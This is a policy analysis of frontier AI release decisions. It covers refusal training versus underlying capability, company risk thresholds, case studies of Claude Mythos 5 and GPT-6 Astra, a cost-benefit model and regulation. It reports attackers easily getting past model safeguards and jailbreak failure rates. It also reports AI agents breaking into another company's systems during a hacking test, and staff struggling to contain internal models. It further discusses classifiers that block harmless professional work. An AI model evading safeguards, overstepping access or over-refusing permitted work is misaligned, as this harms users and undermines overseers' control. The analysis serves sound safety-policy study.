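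The 44% figure represents about 810 answers, while the two best models each gave no more than 18. That difference is too large to attribute to the judge. However, it reflects the models' willingness to answer, and the test doesn't show which model would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. Nobody ran the code to see whether it worked. The requests were also single questions, and Cisco's results suggest that the closed models would do worse in longer conversations. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, with experts judging what they build.

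They also argue that refusing to explain a common security tool protects nobody, because the developer who asked gets no help while an attacker switches to a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for basic questions, which any model can answer. It doesn't apply to the kind of exploit writing that Mythos 5 does far better than Opus 4.8, unless an open-weight model can do it as well.

Many attackers still use closed models. Cisco's Talos security group studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, including sessions with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models to develop attacks and find vulnerabilities, and easily got past the safeguards. They may have preferred closed models because those models are better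 or more convenient, even with some refusals. However, the logs come only from hackers careless enough to expose them, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with an AI company.

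## How findings change decisions about release

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model, or a way past its refusals, has several options short of cancelling the release, each addressing a different part of the problem.

| Choice | What it changes | What it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | Nothing | The capability and every known way of reaching it |
| Retrain the refusals | How often the model declines | What it can do once someone gets past them |
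| Add classifiers | What users of the hosted product can get | What a thief gets from the weights |
| Limit access | Who can use the capability | What those users could do with it |
| Delay | How long defenders and safety teams have to prepare | The model itself |
| Keep the model internal | Outside users can't reach it | Theft, misuse by staff and harmful actions by the model |
| Withhold the weights | Outsiders can't retrain it | Jailbreaks of the hosted version |

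Developers usually combine several of the choices in the table, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but none of them removes the capability. To remove it, a developer would have to filter the pretraining data and retrain the model from scratch, or rely on unlearning, which researchers have so far undone with little effort.

### Thresholds at three companies

Many developers name in advance the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, so they don't have to decide from scratch each time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by what a model could do without safeguards, then consider the safeguards when deciding whether to release it.

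The July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for misuse, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 (help with known chemical or biological weapons) and CB-2 (replacing the experts needed for new ones). Anthropic publishes an assessment of the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems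 without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development too.

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added lower "Tracked" levels for some risks. Its framework lists safety fine-tuning as a mitigation, which implies that refusals should be off when Google compares a model with a threshold. If a model reaches a Critical level, Google assesses the remaining risk using a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe. For misuse, it requires this assessment only for external deployment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judges the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

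OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. In a footnote on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each model could be compared only with the one before it, and many small increases could add up to a total well past the original threshold.

The companies are less strict about what must follow when a model crosses a threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were enough. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues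 that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

For models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which is a weaker promise than the 2025 rule.

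### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included classifiers against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the weights. It applied them as a precaution because it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

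Opus 4 had helped people write much better weapons plans in Anthropic's trial, but nobody tested whether the plans would work. A company that waited for proof would have had to release the model with lighter safeguards or hold it back for months. The 2025 rule favored stronger safeguards when it was unclear whether a model was far enough from the threshold. If those safeguards were unnecessary, they mainly blocked some biology questions and increased spending on security.

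### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to a limited group of organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy*'s table of thresholds has no entry for cybersecurity, so one of the company's most important release decisions didn't depend on that table. This shows some useful flexibility, but outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision from the policy and can't easily tell what would have justified lifting the restriction.

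The restriction lasted about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. In the month before that launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving people from other teams. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' data, to detect attacks spread over many requests. The delay gave defenders time to use the model and Anthropic time to build the classifiers, but it did not change the model's abilities.

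### Claude Mythos 5 and new biological weapons

Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 fell just short of the CB-2 threshold. The evidence that it might have crossed the threshold included the rice exercise and the views of experts who tried the model for weapons work. The experts called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

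The main evidence for lower risk was that the model rarely produced ideas reviewers considered new and had poor strategic judgement. Anthropic also argued that AI usually does worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Nobody had made the model's designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic couldn't say whether they would work.

The wording of the threshold mattered too. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold on May 26, two weeks before the release, "to better track the threat model of concern". The first threshold of this kind, which Anthropic added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The revised one covers models that can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model might well have crossed the 2025 threshold.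 The new definition is more precise, but changing it so soon before such a close decision makes the verdict harder to trust.

Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 anyway. The model passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, as it does with hacking requests. Anthropic also planned to give vetted biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers. For a model that crosses CB-2, Anthropic's policy is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to a new weapon. This is close to what it did for Fable 5, so the finding that the model had not crossed CB-2 may have made little difference to users.

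It made more difference to the security of the weights. For models past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry secure weights against even well-resourced attackers. It kept its existing ASL-3 security for Mythos 5, and acknowledged that a determined, sophisticated state could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The new classifiers would not stop someone who had the weights. Anthropic still judged the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain.

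### GPT-6 Astra and hacking

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. By September 1, it had decided that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. In tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control.

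Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, was weaker evidence because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

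OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It had separately paused some training for two weeks to secure its training systems, after AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. Astra was not one of those agents.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that text, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. According to OpenAI's September account, the safeguards must stop attackers from using the model for serious hacking, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The account doesn't give the date when OpenAI settled on this standard, so outsiders can't check whether development stopped until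 then.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, the failure rate fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Each failure could also matter more, because Astra is much better at hacking. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors accounts and applies stricter refusals to users it considers high-risk.

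OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. The standard version reviews code and helps fix flaws but refuses to write demonstration exploits. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend that access to more defenders. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened the isolation of its internal systems. These measures protect against risks that refusals can't address.

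### Doubts among staff in November 2026

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped believing their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far stronger than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also discussing whether to keep future models internal.

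This is evidence that people who may have seen the tests were seriously concerned, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular model than a published result would be. They were also concerned, at least partly, about what the models might do by themselves, which better refusals of harmful requests wouldn't solve.

Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back models, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is correct because staff can misuse the model and spies can steal it. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. That rule doesn't cover a model whose only new danger is help with weapons.

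### From suppression to policy

If refusal training suppresses a capability without removing it, the safety of a release depends on who can undo the suppression. When a model runs on a company's own servers, an attacker has to get past the refusals and classifiers, avoid detection long enough to finish the work, and start again if the company bans the account or blocks the technique. Otherwise, the attacker has to steal the weights. A hosted model can therefore be acceptably safe despite having a dangerous capability, provided bypasses are difficult, monitoring works and the weights are secure.

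Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain and use it without a company monitoring them, and the developer can't recall their copy. The developer should therefore base the release decision on the model's underlying capability, measured after a serious attempt to remove its refusals and improve its dangerous skills, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. It should also leave a safety margin, because tools and training methods will improve after the release.

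By similar reasoning, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* concludes that o1 seemed safe to offer through a controlled service if OpenAI protected the weights. It also concludes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might have been safe with broader access because they had less chemistry knowledge.

### One decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company has a model that is very good at writing exploits, and attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into the kinds of systems it could help with. With existing tools, 2% succeed. With the model's full ability, 5% would, a rise of 3 percentage points. Each success does $10 million of damage. The added harm in a year is

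added harm = attempts × share with the full capability × rise in success rate × damage per success

Suppose the company publishes the weights and 90% of attackers manage to run the model without its refusals. The added harm would be 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.03 × $10 million = $270 million.

Suppose the company hosts the model, 10% of attackers get past the safeguards, and monitoring stops four-fifths of those before they finish. Then 2% of attackers get the full capability, which adds $6 million in harm. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that someone steals the weights and spreads them, which would do as much damage as publishing them. That adds 0.02 × $270 million = $5.4 million.

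Defenders also benefit. Suppose the open model would prevent $80 million of damage a year because anyone could use it on private code without restrictions. The hosted version would prevent $40 million, partly because its safeguards block some legitimate security work.

| Each year | Hosted | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with the full capability | 2% | 90% |
| Added harm from users | $6 million | $270 million |
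| Expected harm from theft | $5.4 million | – |
| Damage that defenders prevent | $40 million | $80 million |
| Overall effect | $28.6 million gain | $190 million loss |

The company should host this model and keep the weights private. Nearly half of the remaining harm, $5.4 million, comes from possible theft, and even perfect refusals and classifiers would not reduce that part. For the open release, better refusals would help only if they reduced the 90%.

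The decision could be different for a weaker model. If the benefits stayed the same, publishing the weights would break even when the model raised attackers' success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and hosting would break even at about 10.5. On these numbers, the company could host a model that helps attackers nearly 12 times as much as one whose weights it could publish.

Averages like these suit common crimes with limited damage, but they are a poor guide to biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill millions of people and nobody can estimate the probability of an attack succeeding well. A company might reasonably refuse to publish a model with a dangerous biological capability even if the model's average benefit looked larger than its average harm.

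### Three objections

Developers often argue that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. Google explicitly allows for this argument when other models are as capable as its own and have few safeguards. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. In most other cases, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

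The argument holds only if it counts benefits as well as harms. Suppose a rival has already published a model that provides 2.5 of the 3 points in the example. The new model then adds only half a point, and the harm from publishing it falls to $45 million. That is less than the original $80 million benefit, but the benefit also shrinks because defenders can use the rival's model. If that model already provides the same five-sixths of their benefit, publishing the new one prevents only another $13 million of damage, and the company should still keep the weights private. The rival's model can change the decision only if it has helped attackers proportionally more than defenders.

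A rival model with published weights is a stronger comparison than a competitor's hosted model. Attackers will still be able to use the published weights, but the competitor could tighten its safeguards or withdraw its model at any time. The company should also compare the two models' abilities on the same hard tasks.

A second objection is that defenders need these abilities too. This is especially convincing in cybersecurity, where the same search finds flaws for attackers to exploit and for software makers to fix. OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the people who maintain the software. Vetted access can provide much of this benefit, but it favours organisations that a company already trusts. A small hospital's security team may need the help just as much and find it harder to get approval. Open weights avoid that problem, which is the best reason to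 publish models whose dangerous abilities are modest.

Safeguards can also block harmless work. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's new classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely between users. A novelist might never notice the classifiers, while a biologist would have most professional questions answered by the older model. Anthropic accepted this to release Fable 5 sooner and said it would narrow the classifiers later.

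In the example, the company should loosen its safeguards if doing so would let defenders prevent another $15 million of damage but double the share of attackers who get through, from 2% to 4%, because the added harm would be $6 million. If the model raised attackers' success rate by 10 points instead of 3, the same change would add $20 million of harm, more than the $15 million prevented, and the company should keep the stricter safeguards. How much over-refusal a company should accept therefore depends on the model's underlying capability, which the company needs to measure before it can set its classifiers sensibly.

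### What the rules require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, including open-weight ones. Signatories must set risk levels in advance, test their models, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They normally have to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before releasing it, and to involve independent evaluators.

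The code also addresses suppressed capabilities. For monitoring after release, signatories must generally give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The code makes exceptions for models that are similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. Even so, this requirement goes further than most companies' voluntary practice in early 2025.

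California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of the most compute-intensive models must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part in it. They have to report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't cap models' capabilities or require state approval before release.

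SB 53 covers smaller disasters than the companies' own policies. It counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California could therefore require a developer to disclose a risk that falls well below the developer's own threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic addresses the state's definition in a separate compliance document.

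President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on June 2, 2026. Among other things, it set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Four weeks later, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so the testers could examine both before a broad release. The company also promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for testing.

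Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, described the common standard it wanted as voluntary, and called for binding rules that would apply equally to all leading developers. In mid-2026, government testing before release therefore still seems to have depended largely on companies' cooperation. But the government could stop a model after release, as it had shown that month by using export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company could follow the disclosure rules and pass its own tests without knowing what finding would lead the government to intervene.
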